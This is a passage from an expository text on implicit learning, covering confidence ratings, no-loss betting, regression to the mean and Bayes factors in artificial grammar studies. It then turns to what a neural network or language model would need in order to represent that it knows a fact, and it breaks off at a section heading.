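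The newer classification seems reasonable, because people can find a string familiar without knowing which of its features makes it so. A 2008 study by Scott and Dienes also suggests that familiarity differs from conscious knowledge of structure. They asked people to rate how familiar each string felt, and these ratings predicted people's judgments whatever the judgments were based on. But when people used rules or recollection, their judgments distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical strings better than the ratings alone could, as we would expect if they had consciously worked out part of the grammar and did not rely entirely on familiarity.

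A simpler explanation for many of these differences is that people choose "rules" or "recollection" when they are more confident. In Dienes and Scott's second experiment, average confidence was 74% for rules and 76% for memory, but only 66% for intuition. Dienes reports that Andy Mealor tested this explanation with reaction times. People took longer over answers they attributed to unconscious structural knowledge, and they were also slower when less confident. The difference in reaction time between conscious and unconscious structural knowledge remained when Mealor controlled for confidence. This makes it less likely that confidence explains everything, although people's ratings may be too imprecise to remove its influence completely.

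Riccardo Pedersini found a difference between conscious and unconscious structural knowledge that does not depend on how people behave. Skin conductance, which changes as people sweat, differed between right and wrong answers. The size of this gap was similar across the categories that indicate unconscious structural knowledge, and similar across those that indicate conscious structural knowledge, but strikingly different between the two groups.

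Unconscious knowledge can be more accurate than conscious knowledge. People can intercept a moving object by following a simple rule. Reed, McLeod and Dienes found in 2010 that people did not know that they knew this rule, and that their conscious beliefs about it were systematically wrong.

Scott and Dienes, in *Knowledge applied to new domains*, found a similar advantage when people had to apply a grammar to different symbols or to a different sense, such as hearing instead of sight. Answers that people thought they had chosen at random were right 60% of the time, while those they attributed to conscious decisions were not reliably above chance. Dienes and Altmann's 1997 results with letters and colours had suggested the same pattern. It may arise because people who look for a rule connecting the two kinds of material often find a wrong one.

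Dienes partly uses the hierarchy to explain the division between conscious and unconscious structural knowledge. To test a possible rule, such as "perhaps no string can start with X", a person has to represent it as a possibility and not yet as a fact. Factuality is then already explicit, so it is a short step from "it is a fact that an M can start a string" to "I know that an M can start a string". People who absorb the structure by looking at examples do not have to represent any rule as possible or true, so their learning does not bring them close to knowing that they know the structure.

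Some psychologists, including Shanks and Axel Cleeremans, prefer models in which a single neural network does all the learning. Dienes argues that his account is compatible with these models if all the network's structural knowledge is unconscious. If another component monitored the network, the same learning could produce both conscious and unconscious judgments. Guesses and intuitions would then draw on the same structural knowledge, and the only difference would be that a person with an intuition also represents that they know the answer. The 2005 experiments fit this idea, since guesses and intuitions did not differ reliably in accuracy in either experiment.

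## Could such results come from cautious reporting or weak statistics?

The evidence that people know more than they realise depends on their meaning "guess" literally. In everyday speech, people often call an answer a guess when they are merely unsure of it. Someone who says "guess" whenever they are not fairly sure will beat chance on their guesses, even though they know that they have some basis for their answers. Psychologists call this response bias, and it is the oldest objection to the guessing criterion.

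### How caution can look like unconscious knowledge

Signal detection theory separates how much information people have from how much they require before they commit to an answer. Suppose each string in a grammar experiment gives Emma a feeling of fit, on a scale where zero is neutral. Grammatical strings average half a unit above zero and ungrammatical strings half a unit below. Within each kind, the feeling varies with a standard deviation of one unit, so the two kinds overlap. If Emma calls a string grammatical whenever the feeling is above zero, she is right 69% of the time.

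The further the feeling is from zero, the more likely she is to be right, and she knows this. At one unit from zero, for example, her answer has a 73% chance of being correct. The table shows what happens if she says "guess" whenever her confidence is below a certain level.

| Says "guess" when less sure than | Answers called guesses | Guesses right | Other answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 7% | 51% | 70% |
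| 62% | 34% | 56% | 76% |
| 73% | 62% | 61% | 82% |

Emma has the same knowledge in every row and is always aware of it. Only her caution changes, but in the last row her guesses are about as accurate as the guesses in the grammar experiments.

The zero-correlation criterion is less vulnerable to this bias. In every row Emma is more often right when she does not say "guess", so the criterion would correctly classify her knowledge as conscious. But it can fail if her caution varies. If she required 55% confidence for one string and 75% for the next, her "guess" and "sure" answers would become more similar in accuracy, and a small experiment might not detect the remaining difference.

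Dienes (2004), in *Assumptions of Subjective Measures of Unconscious Mental States*, replies that it matters where the bias arises. If Emma thinks "I have some idea" and says "guess", her report is wrong. But she may need a strong feeling before she even *thinks* that she knows. Without one, she thinks "I'm guessing" and reports that accurately. In that case the bias prevents her from representing that she knows, rather than concealing conscious knowledge. The distinction is good, but both cases produce the same percentages, so the percentages do not show which occurs in the experiments.

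Dienes also describes a study in which Twyman told some people that they were underconfident, after which they said "guess" less often. Their remaining guesses were as accurate as before with one grammar but less accurate with a more noticeable one, because people had moved some of the correct guesses into a higher confidence category. This shift looks like a correction of excessive caution, but Dienes suggests that the warning may instead have made people look for clues, such as how quickly an answer came to mind, and infer from them that they knew. According to higher-order thought theory, such a conscious inference would not make the knowledge conscious.

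### Betting on an answer

In 2007 Persaud, McLeod and Cowey proposed replacing confidence ratings with bets. After classifying each string, participants staked a small or a large amount, such as £1 or £2, which they won if they were right and lost if they were wrong. They classified 81% of the strings correctly but chose the large stake less often than they should have. Persaud and colleagues took this as a sign that the participants were unaware of their knowledge.

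The reasoning is that anyone with any confidence should bet high. A person whose chance of being right is *p* gains, on average, (2*p* − 1) times the stake. If *p* is 0.6, that is 20 pence on a £1 bet and 40 pence on a £2 bet. But many people dislike losing money more than they like winning it. Someone who feels a loss twice as strongly as an equal gain will prefer the larger stake only when more than two-thirds sure. They would bet low on many answers they had some confidence in, so betting would bring back the caution it was meant to remove.

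Dienes and Seth (2009), in *Gambling on the unconscious*, compared betting with verbal confidence reports. Forty students staked one or two sweets on each classification, and 30 others said "guess" or "sure". The groups learned about equally well. The betting group chose the low option 63% of the time, and the verbal group 46%. The difference in accuracy between high- and low-confidence answers was 10 points for bets and 15 for verbal reports. The data ruled out an advantage for betting of more than 2 points.

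Fifty of these students also said what they would pay for one of ten tickets in a lottery with a £10 prize, and then with a £100 prize. Among those who bet sweets, students who would pay less appeared to have less conscious knowledge (a correlation of .52). Those who gave verbal reports showed no such relation. The groups were small (30 and 20 students), but the difference between the two correlations was statistically reliable, and it is what one would expect if fear of losing affects the bets.

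#### A bet that nobody can lose

Dienes and Seth then removed the possibility of loss. Another 30 students classified each string and picked one of two shuffled, face-down cards, one of which was marked "SWEET". They could bet on their classification or on the card. They won a sweet if the bet succeeded and lost nothing if it failed, and Dienes and Seth told them to choose the card if they had no preference. Anyone even slightly more than 50% sure of an answer should therefore bet on it.

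The students bet on the card 28% of the time. When they did, their classifications were still right 58% of the time, compared with 75% when they backed their own answer. Willingness to take risks made no detectable difference. These bets are stronger evidence than verbal reports of guessing, because the students acted as if their answers were no better than chance, and the result cannot be due to an unusual understanding of the word "guess".

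The students might have had some confidence when they classified the string but lost it by the time they bet. Mealor and Dienes (2012), in *No-loss gambling shows the speed of the unconscious*, therefore had people make both choices with a single key press while the string was still on the screen. The 27 people in the analysis chose the random gamble 42% of the time, and they classified 60% of the strings correctly on those trials.

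Some doubts remain because, as Mealor and Dienes acknowledge, people may misunderstand randomness or may "probability match", dividing their choices in proportion to the odds. Someone who is 60% sure might then back their own answer six times out of ten and choose the gamble the other four. A slightly better chance of winning a sweet also gives people little reason to bet carefully.

Psychologists also use bets with children and animals, who cannot give verbal confidence ratings. Rhesus monkeys trained to stake tokens on their answers staked more when they were right, but they did better than chance even when they staked the least. By the usual criteria, they had both conscious and unconscious knowledge. But Dienes and Seth point out that a simple learning program can also learn to bet well. So good betting is weaker evidence of knowing that one knows in a monkey than in an adult who can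 also say "I know".

### What a test of awareness has to ask

In 1994, David Shanks and Mark St. John set out two requirements for tests of awareness. Under their information criterion, the test must measure awareness of the information that people use to perform the task. If people classify strings by remembered letter pairs, their failure to state the rules of the grammar does not show whether they are aware of those pairs. Under their sensitivity criterion, the test must detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. An open question such as "What did you notice?" can miss fragments that people would recognise if they saw them.

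Confidence ratings satisfy the information criterion for judgment knowledge because they concern the judgment itself, whatever its basis. The sensitivity criterion is harder to satisfy. Many critics prefer objective tests, in which people count as aware if they can choose the right answer more often than chance. Dienes objects that these tests would wrongly count blindsight as conscious sight.

For Dienes and Perner's hierarchy, Dienes is right, because an objective test does not show whether people represent that they know. But the reports must still be sensitive, so researchers who conclude from a report that awareness was absent have to show that the report would have revealed any awareness.

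### When a small study finds no awareness

Researchers often test awareness after a task and conclude that people had none if their scores are not significantly above chance. But a non-significant result can also mean that the study was too small. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, examined this problem in 73 articles on contextual cuing, a task in which people search for a letter T among Ls. People come to find the T faster in displays that recur, though they often seem unable to recognize those displays.

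Of 181 awareness tests, 78.5% were not significant, but about 95% should have been nonsignificant if no participants were aware. Among articles that gave enough information, the average score was 0.31 standard deviations above chance. The typical study had 16 participants, which gave it only about a 21% chance of detecting an effect of that size. An 80% chance would require 84 participants. Studies with more test trials found awareness more often, as one would expect if participants had some awareness.

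The awareness tests were also weak because people learn only a few of the displays. Someone who recognises two of 12 repeated displays and guesses on the rest will call 58% of them familiar, compared with 50% of the new ones. The search task can detect such limited learning because it averages hundreds of response times, while the awareness test may have only 24 trials.

Testing the group average may hide awareness in another way. *Increasing power for detecting awareness* points out that a group can average exactly chance when some members score above chance and others below.

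Weak statistics are a bigger problem for the zero-correlation criterion in the grammar experiments than for the guessing criterion. The zero-correlation criterion rests on a null result, which a small or noisy experiment can easily produce. The guessing criterion requires guesses to beat chance, which is harder to show with a small sample, so low power cannot explain why they so often do.

### Mistakes in reports do not cancel out

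Regression to the mean is a more serious problem for the guessing criterion. Suppose someone consciously knows the answer for 500 of 1,000 strings and gets 90% right. They have no idea about the other 500 and get half of them right. They have no unconscious knowledge, but they press the wrong confidence key on one string in five.

The answers the person labels "guess" consist of 400 real guesses, of which 200 are right, and 100 known answers, of which 90 are right. That makes 290 out of 500, or 58%, which is what Dienes and Seth found. The person mislabels equally many answers in each direction, but these errors do not cancel out when researchers examine only the "guesses", because every mislabelled answer in that group is one the person knew.

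Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, shows that regression to the mean also occurs when researchers select "unaware" people after an experiment. Some people with the lowest awareness scores are less aware, but others were unlucky on the test. On average, the selected people's true awareness is therefore closer to the whole group's average than their scores are, and so is their performance on the main task.

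Shanks tested this on a contextual cuing experiment with 40 people. In the awareness test, they had to say which quarter of the screen contained a hidden target, so chance was 25%. Fourteen people scored at or below chance in the first half of the test, yet they had been 116 milliseconds faster with repeated displays, which looks like unconscious learning. But in the second half, nine of them improved and only two got worse, and as a group they were no longer at chance.

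His remedy is to select people with one measure of awareness and check them with another, for example by using the odd trials of a test for one and the even trials for the other. If they still score at chance on the second measure, regression cannot explain their performance. Better still, researchers can make the task so hard that nobody is aware, so they don't have to select anyone.

Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin disputed Shanks's argument in 2021, and *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* defends it against them. *Kelley's Paradox and strength skewness in research on unconscious mental processes* extends the argument to studies that compare old and new items people fail to tell apart. The basic point seems beyond dispute, since regression occurs between any two imperfectly correlated measures. Whether it is large enough to explain the result remains open in each case.

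A rough calculation suggests that mistaken bets could explain the result of Dienes and Seth's card game. Suppose that people were right on 80% of the answers they consciously knew and 50% of their real guesses. For them to be right 58% of the time when they bet on the cards, about 27% of those bets would have to have been mistakes, made on answers they knew. Because people seldom bet on the cards, that is only about one in nine of the answers they knew. That many lapses is conceivable in a long series of similar strings.

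### Noisy measures hide real correlations

Researchers sometimes argue that learning must be unconscious because the people who learned most were no more aware than the others. This inference requires reliable measures, on which people would get similar scores if they took the test again. Noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

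If the true correlation is .60 and the two measures have reliabilities of .50 and .32, the observed correlation will be about .24. A study would need about 130 people to have a good chance of detecting it. Awareness measures are often this unreliable. *Progressing, not regressing* analysed 18 experiments and found that only four had an awareness measure with a reliability of at least .70.

*Correlation analysis to investigate unconscious mental processes* (Malejka, Vadillo and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed a study by Salvador and others in which a cue told people to suppress a memory. How well people suppressed the memory did not correlate significantly with how aware they were of the cue. Once the reanalysis took reliability into account, support for an unconscious process ranged from none to moderate, depending on how strong a correlation one would expect from a conscious process. Dienes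 and Shanks both co-wrote the paper, so the two sides agree on this problem.

In the grammar experiments, researchers compare confidence and accuracy across one person's answers, not across people, so this formula does not apply directly. But noise has a similar effect. If people use the confidence scale erratically, the relation between confidence and accuracy weakens, and they seem less aware than they are.

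### Evidence for a true zero

Dienes recommends using Bayes factors to decide whether a null result is evidence that there is no effect. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are if there is an effect of a plausible size with how probable they are if there is none. By convention, a value above 3 is reasonable evidence for an effect, and a value below 1/3 is reasonable evidence for its absence. A value in between means that the data are not informative enough to decide.

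Suppose that people are on average 0.3 points more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Suppose also that conscious knowledge would produce a difference of up to about 10 points, with small differences more likely than large ones (modelled here as half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points). The 0.3-point difference would be non-significant in a conventional test whether its standard error was 5 points or 1 point. If the standard error is 5 points, the data are only about 1.4 times as likely with no true difference as with one, which is almost no evidence either way. If it is 1 point, the data are about four times as likely with no true difference as with one, which is some evidence that the true difference is zero.

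Vadillo and colleagues calculated Bayes factors for 96 awareness tests from studies of contextual cuing. Most favoured no awareness, but none of these did so strongly, and some of the others strongly favoured awareness. Contextual cuing may therefore be unconscious in some experiments, but these studies were too small to establish that.

*Avoiding pitfalls* (Leganes-Fonteneau, Scott and colleagues, including Dienes, 2021) uses Bayes factors to sort individual participants by awareness. It classifies someone as unaware only if that person's answers provide evidence of no awareness, and puts unclear cases in a third group. This should reduce regression to the mean, because a few unlucky answers are no longer enough to classify someone as unaware. But the method requires many trials per person, and it does not correct reports that are wrong for other reasons. If people use a confidence scale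 carelessly, a large experiment may provide strong evidence that their reports are unrelated to their accuracy, even though they had some idea of when they were right.

### How much of the evidence on grammars survives?

Most of these reanalyses concern contextual cuing, subliminal perception and conditioning, and their implications for artificial grammars vary by result. Claims based only on finding no relation between confidence and accuracy are now weak unless a Bayes factor supports them. The finding that guesses are more accurate than chance is solid and holds when people bet on cards, though lapses could explain it.

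Dienes argues that a measure is also more credible if the answers it separates differ as a theory predicts. In Mealor and Dienes's second experiment, a deadline reduced accuracy from 81% to 60% when people backed their own answers, but only from 61% to 58% when they chose the gamble. This difference may reflect two kinds of knowledge, but Mealor and Dienes acknowledge that they cannot rule out the same proportional loss in both kinds of answer. The deadline removed about two-thirds of the confident answers' advantage over chance. The same proportional loss would have left the guesses at about 54%, and with 27 people the experiment could not distinguish that from 58%.

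The best evidence comes from transfer experiments by Dienes and Altmann and by Scott and Dienes, in which people applied a grammar to new material. If caution or lapses explained the results, guesses should be *less* accurate than confident answers, as they are in Emma's case. But in these experiments, guesses seem to have been at least as accurate as the other answers.

If confidence ratings were pure noise, guesses and confident answers would be equally accurate. Noise is an unlikely explanation for Dienes and Altmann's result, because the same volunteers' ratings did reflect their accuracy on the material they had studied. Guesses can still turn out more accurate than confident answers by chance. In Shanks's reanalysis, the 14 "unaware" people showed a larger learning effect than the whole group, which he attributes to sampling error. The transfer results need a large replication with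 no-loss bets.

*The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes* (Shanks, Malejka and Vadillo, 2021) argues more generally that comparing performance with awareness usually cannot show whether one process or two produced them. Like Whittlesea and Dorken's objection, this matters less for Dienes and Perner's hierarchy, which requires only that people really do not know that they know some of their answers.

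Shanks's remedy could show whether such answers exist. People would classify every string twice and bet each time on their answer or on a card. If lapses explain the accuracy of guesses, people would rarely choose the card both times for a string they knew how to classify. In the example with 1,000 strings, accuracy would fall from 58% for a single "guess" to 52% for strings labelled "guess" twice. If people have knowledge that they do not know they have, accuracy should stay close to 58%.

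## What would a neural network need in order to represent that it knows a fact?

Psychologists have to infer what people represent from their answers, ratings and bets. With an artificial neural network, researchers can also record its internal states and change them to see the effect. But they still have to decide which state would count as representing that the network knows something.

Suppose a network has learned to respond to questions about countries' capitals by either naming a city or replying "I don't know". When asked about France, it answers "Paris". The answer alone does not show how much of "I know that Paris is the capital of France" the network represents.

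### Weights and activations

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit has an activation, a number that changes with the input. Each connection has a weight, which changes during learning and usually stays fixed afterwards. A unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, computes its own activation from the total and passes on this activation, but not the weights. An activation of 2 through a weight of 0.5 has the same effect as an activation of 1 through a weight of 1, so different weights could have produced the activation that later units receive.

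Dienes and Perner concluded that a network of this kind cannot represent the knowledge in its weights as accurate or inaccurate. To do so, it would need a state that refers to that knowledge, but its parts pass only activations to one another.

Cleeremans (1997), in *Principles for Implicit Learning*, defines knowledge as implicit when it can influence processing but cannot, at that time, itself be represented. For example, a thermostat may be wired to turn on the heating below a certain temperature, or it may run a program that contains a rule to do so. Both do the same job, but only the program could also use the rule for another purpose.

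Cleeremans inferred that systems which store their knowledge as symbols cannot have implicit knowledge, because a system that can read a rule to apply it could also read it to examine it. This follows from his definition but not from Dienes and Perner's. Under theirs, the attitude of knowing is still implicit in a system that could examine its rule but never has, just as it is in a person who could infer that they know something but hasn't done so.

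Weights can represent facts about the world. Jiménez and Cleeremans suggested that adjusting a connection is merely a process. Perner and Dienes replied with an example in which a network strengthens a connection whenever the two units it joins are active together. If the units represent A and B, the weight has the function of indicating that A and B occur together. The weight can also be wrong, for example if the unit for A responds to something else on a dark night.

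Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, classifies knowledge in networks differently, using an idea from the philosopher Martin Davies. A program that looks up "Paris is the capital of France" in a database has explicit knowledge in Davies's sense. A network has tacit knowledge if some internal structure plays the same causal role, even though researchers need special methods to find it. Budding argues that language models can have such knowledge. This classification covers how a system stores the fact about France, but not whether the system represents that it knows the fact, which neither a database entry nor a weight does.

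The activations are therefore a more promising place to look. The weights produce a pattern of activation that stands for "Paris", and another activation could indicate whether that pattern is accurate. The network would then represent that it knows the answer, without representing anything about the weights that produced the answer. It might also learn about its weights indirectly. From a record of its past answers, it could learn that it is reliable about capitals, much as people learn about their habits by observing themselves.

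### Why a calibrated probability is not enough

Many networks assign a probability to each possible answer. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that 90% of the answers assigned a probability of 90% are correct. Calibration alone does not show that a network represents how much it knows, because training that rewards only good predictions can produce calibrated probabilities.

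Suppose that there are two possible answers, and that one of them is right for a fraction *q* of the questions the network cannot tell apart. The network gives that answer a probability of *p*. A common training method penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, so its average penalty is

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

The expected penalty is lowest when *p* = *q*, so a network that minimises it will be calibrated. But the calculation does not require the network to have a state about its own predictions.

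The network's probability carries information about the network's accuracy without representing that accuracy, much as a weather forecast does for the forecaster. "A 70% chance of rain" is about rain, not about forecasts, although someone who knows that the forecaster is calibrated can infer that such forecasts come true 70% of the time. Similarly, the function of the network's probability is to indicate how likely it is that Paris is the capital of France, and that likelihood is part of the content of the network's knowledge.

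The probability a network gives to "yes" does not by itself indicate whether it knows the answer. A well-informed network might give "yes" a probability of 99% for "Is Paris the capital of France?" and 1% for "Is Lyon the capital of France?", even though it knows the answer to both. As in the proposed test for animals, a state that indicated knowing would be the same for both questions.

The probability a language model assigns to a word also depends on phrasing. The model might split its probability almost equally between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris". Neither reply would then be much more than 50% likely, even though the model had no uncertainty about which city is the capital.

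The same kind of number can represent accuracy if the network is trained differently. If designers train a network to give a percentage with each answer, and reward it according to whether the *answer* was right, the percentage acquires the function of indicating how reliable the answer is.

### What an observer can read and what the network uses

Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a network's activations whether the network will answer correctly. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry that information, but the network may not use it. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, although the child's body does not use those bones to indicate age.

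Researchers can test whether the network uses a state by changing that state. If increasing an activation makes the network reply "I don't know" to the question about France, that activation helps to control whether the network answers. But it may not represent whether the network knows the answer. Perhaps the network learned only the capitals of countries that its training data mentioned often. An activation that responded only to rare country names would then make the network say "I don't know" when it didn't know the capital.

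Budding describes a similar ambiguity in a network that distinguishes cats from dogs. Its behaviour may fit both the rule that cats have pointy ears and the rule that they have slitted pupils, until someone tests it on an animal with only one of these features. For the network that names capitals, the equivalent test would use a rarely mentioned country whose capital it has learned and a famous country whose capital it has not.

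A network can also use detailed knowledge without any state indicating that it has that knowledge. *Know thyself* (Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans, 2010) describes a network that learned to predict the next element of sequences produced by an artificial grammar. Its internal activations came to reflect the structure of the grammar and guided its predictions. An observer could find this structure in the activations, but the network could express it only by predicting the next element.

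On Dienes and Perner's definition, a state represents "known" as opposed to "not known" only if its function is to indicate that difference. Its function depends on why the network has the state. Researchers can record a network's training, whereas biologists have to reconstruct evolution. If training preserved the state because it separated right answers from wrong ones, its function concerns accuracy. But if rare names and wrong answers always occurred together in training, the state's history fits either function, indicating rare names or indicating wrong answers. The history of the magnets in Dretske's bacteria is ambiguous in the same way. Further training on cases where one occurs without the other could give the state a more definite function.

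### From a switch to something the network believes

Suppose a state has the function of indicating "not known", and its only effect is to make the network reply "I don't know". Perner and Dienes would call this procedural knowledge, because the state is not part of what the network takes as true.

They add that such a marker makes the distinction explicit only as a property, without attributing it to anything. In the capitals task, the marker would mean only "not known", and it would be clear from the question which capital is not known. This works when people ask about one country at a time. If someone asks for the capitals of France and Bhutan together, a single "not known" marker does not determine which capital the network should leave out.

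A network's knowledge of what it knows becomes declarative when the network believes that it knows some facts and not others. It would have to represent that it does not know the capital of Bhutan, and use that fact as it uses facts about geography. For example, it might look up the capital of Bhutan but not the capital of France, or work out that it can complete half of a list of capitals.

One such use would not prove much, because training could have produced two separate switches, one for replying "I don't know" and one for looking things up. The evidence is stronger if the network combines "not known" with other information in ways that its training never rewarded. It is unclear how many uses are enough, and Perner and Dienes give no number.

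Writing "I don't know" is also weak evidence that a network represents whether it knows a fact. A network trained on human writing may have learned that people often give this reply to questions about obscure countries. It could then give the same reply without having any state that indicates whether it knows the answer.

### The capital of France at every level

In the notation of the earlier sections, the individual is France and the property is having Paris as its capital. The table lists the evidence that would show each level of explicitness in the network. As before, each row includes everything explicit in the rows above it.

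| Made explicit | What the network represents | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Property | "Paris" | One state for Paris and others for other cities, with the name it gives depending on which state it is in |
| Individual and predication | "France has Paris as its capital" | When it handles France and Italy together, a state that links each country to its own capital, so that exchanging the links exchanges the answers |
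| Time and factuality | "It is a fact that France has Paris as its capital" | It can reason from the supposition that the capital is Lyon and still give Paris as the real one, unless researchers change the state that keeps the two apart |
| Attitude | "It is known that France has Paris as its capital" | A state that separates knowledge from guesses, including on new kinds of question, and that the network uses as a premise |
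| Knower | "I know that France has Paris as its capital" | Different states for its own knowledge and for someone else's |

At the lowest level of explicitness, the word "France" in the question triggers the network's "Paris" state. The network doesn't have to record which country Paris belongs to because the question already specifies it, just as pointing specifies the object in the naming game.

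Perner and Dienes illustrate knowledge without explicit factuality with a calculator that displays 11 when given the equation *y* = 2*x* + 1 and the value *x* = 5. It cannot pretend that the answer is 12, or say how confident it is in 11. A network that could only answer "Paris" would have the same limits. To test whether a network represents time explicitly, one could ask it about Brazil, whose capital was Rio de Janeiro until 1960 and is now Brasília. If it does, it should be able to keep both facts without confusing them.

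The level of attitude requires more than detecting right answers. A network might name the largest city whenever it is asked for the capital of a country it has not learned about. It would be right about France but wrong about Australia, where it would say "Sydney". Its answer "Paris" would be right by luck, so it would lack the proper cause that knowledge requires. A state that indicated only accuracy would be the same for this guess as for a fact the network had learned. To find a state that represents knowing, researchers would have to compare learned answers with lucky ones.

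To test whether an internal state indicates knowledge, researchers could change it while the network is guessing the name of a city. If the state does indicate knowledge, the network should start to express confidence in its guess but still name the same city. If the city changes too, the state is probably related to geography.

To test whether the network represents who knows a fact, a user could say that they have just looked up the capital of Bhutan, without naming it. If the network has not learned the capital, it should represent that the user knows the answer and the network does not. For a small child and the capital of France, it should represent that the network knows the answer and the child does not. This requires a state that varies with who has the knowledge, but not a rich idea of a self with a past and a point of view.

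### Networks that bet on another network's answers

Pasquali and colleagues simulated the betting experiments of Persaud, McLeod and Cowey, which included the blindsight patient G.Y. and people who had learned an artificial grammar. In each simulation, one network performs a task and a second network learns to bet high or low on whether the first network's response is right.

In the simulations of blindsight and grammar learning, the answering network is trained to reproduce its input. A layer of comparator units sits between the two networks, and each unit calculates the difference between one part of the input and the corresponding part of the output. The betting network receives these differences and learns to bet high when the answer is right.

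To simulate blindsight, 15 pairs of networks learned at the same time to recognise the positions of a stimulus and to bet. The researchers tested them on the original patterns and on noisier versions, which represented faint lights. To simulate the grammar task, the researchers first trained the betting network on random patterns. They then reset the answering network and trained it on grammatical strings, leaving the betting network unchanged. A short training period represented implicit learning, and a long one represented the condition in which Persaud and colleagues told people the rules.

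Pasquali and colleagues measured awareness by the percentage of good bets, meaning high bets on right answers and low bets on wrong ones. Noisier patterns reduced good bets from 66% to 48.5%, although accuracy hardly changed. In the grammar simulation, good bets rose from 56% after short training to 65% after long training. They concluded that their results fit the human data well.

However, this percentage also depends on how often the networks bet high and how often they are right. The figures in *Know thyself* make it possible to calculate how well the bets separated right answers from wrong ones:

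| | Right overall | Bets that were high | Right after a high bet | Right after a low bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G.Y., faint lights | 74% | 18% | 67% | 76% |
| Networks, noisy patterns | 78.5% | 31% | 94% | 72% |
| G.Y., clear lights | 90% | 74% | 97% | 69% |
| Networks, clear patterns | 80% | 55% | 92% | 66% |
| Networks, short grammar training | 72% | 45% | 81% | 65% |
| Networks, long grammar training | 98% | 64% | 99% | 96% |

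When the lights were faint, G.Y.'s high bets were no more accurate than his low bets. But the networks' high bets on noisy patterns were 22 points more accurate than their low bets, nearly as large a gap as the 26 points for clear patterns. The noise mainly made the networks bet low more often, so this simulation reproduces caution better than it reproduces a lack of knowledge about one's own answers.

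The grammar simulation has a similar problem. After long training, 65% of the networks' bets were good, but betting high equally often at random would have produced 63%. After short training, 56% were good, compared with 48% for random betting. By this measure, the bets matched the accuracy of the answers better in the networks with short training, which stood for *implicit* learners.

#### Do the betting networks represent knowing?

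The simulations still offer a useful design for representing accuracy. Pasquali and colleagues contrast this design with models in which confidence depends on the strength of the signal that also determines the answer, like Emma's feeling of fit. Their betting network uses a separate signal, the mismatch between input and output. After practising on random patterns, it could also judge answers about a grammar it had never encountered. The researchers therefore regard its knowledge as attitude-explicit.

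Of the four conditions for knowledge, the bets come closest to representing that an answer is accurate, because training gave them that function. But "accurate" here means that the output matches the input, so the comparator would not detect a misleading input. The betting network only ever evaluates one answer, so nothing in it indicates which answer is accurate. It also has no state that indicates whether the answering network relies on its answer or whether the answer has a proper cause. By Dienes and Perner's standard, the betting network represents something like "accurate" but lacks the content needed to represent "it is known that the string is grammatical".

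The comparator also could not check an answer to the question "What is the capital of France?" It works because the correct output is a copy of the input, and this question does not contain its answer. A network that monitored factual answers would need other evidence, such as the internal activations that led to the answer.

In the third simulation, the answering network chose cards from four decks, while the betting network received the answering network's internal activations and learned from wins and losses. When the betting network learned slowly, its bets improved later than the card choices, as people's bets did. Pasquali and colleagues deny that these bets are attitude-explicit, because the betting network depends on the processes that produce the choice.

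They seem right about the bets, but a better reason is that training rewarded high bets on winning cards. A high bet therefore indicates that the card will win, which is a fact about the card. Dienes and Perner's definition does not require the monitoring state to be independent of the process it monitors. If researchers trained a network to judge from internal activations whether answers on many subjects were right, its judgments could have the function of indicating accuracy.

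Pasquali and colleagues do not claim that their networks are conscious. Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues argue in *Learning to be conscious* that experience also requires a system to have learned to care more about some of its states than others. A network could represent that it knows the capital of France without meeting this condition.

### Could explicitness be a matter of memory strength?

ACT-R, a computer model of the mind, suggests a simpler account. It keeps facts in one memory and rules for using them in another. Each fact has a strength, and ACT-R can retrieve the fact only if that strength is above a threshold. On this account, a memory is explicit when it is strong enough to retrieve and use in many ways, including speech, so the system doesn't need to represent that it knows the fact.

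In ACT-R, a fact becomes stronger with frequent and recent use. If *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the times since each use, its basic strength is usually

*B* = ln(*t*₁^−0.5 + *t*₂^−0.5 + …)

A fact used 1, 4 and 16 days ago has a strength of ln(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.56. A fact used only once, 16 days ago, has a strength of about −1.39. If the threshold is zero, only the first fact can be retrieved.

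In their commentary, Alibali and Koedinger used differences in memory strength to explain why children's gestures sometimes reveal solutions that they cannot put into words. A weak memory might be enough to trigger a simple, well-practised gesture but not a complex sentence. In another commentary, *Implicit versus explicit*, Taatgen (1999) complained that Dienes and Perner's theory does not explain how implicit and explicit *learning* differ. Taatgen proposed that implicit learning consists of the mechanisms built into the mind, while explicit learning consists of strategies that exploit them. Automatic strengthening would be such a mechanism, and deliberately repeating a fact to remember it would be such a strategy.

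Perner and Dienes doubted that children practise gesturing about algebra more than they practise talking about it. They also asked how strength could show that something is a fact, since a person can know a procedure well yet consider it unreliable. A skill may become harder to describe as practice strengthens it.

The difficulty is that the formula includes the times when a memory was used but not whether its content is true. Someone who has often heard people call Sydney the capital of Australia may have a strong memory of the claim and still know that it is false.

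ACT-R can handle this by storing a second fact, such as "it is a mistake that Sydney is the capital". It can also contain a rule that produces "I don't know" when retrieval fails, but the failure signal indicates only whether a memory is available, not whether it is accurate. If the second fact stops the system from relying on the first, the explanation depends on what the system represents, not on strength alone. Perner and Dienes therefore saw no inconsistency between ACT-R and their theory, although they were unsure whether it could capture all their distinctions. For example, they asked what makes one of its memories mean "the list has 'hare' in it" and not merely "list with 'hare' in it", apart from the intentions of its builders.

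Researchers could compare the two accounts by training a network on many repetitions of a false answer, each marked as a mistake. If explicitness depends only on strength, the network should become more likely to report that it knows the answer. If the network has a separate state for accuracy, repetition could make the answer easier to retrieve without making that report more likely.

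## Which of these levels have been found in language models?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and usually trained further to answer questions as a helpful assistant. It can write "I know that Paris is the capital of France", but it may only be copying how people talk. Researchers can examine the model's activations instead of its words. However, a signal in them that predicts wrong answers may only track how hard the question looks, like the activation in the previous section that responded to rare country names.

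### Properties and the things that have them

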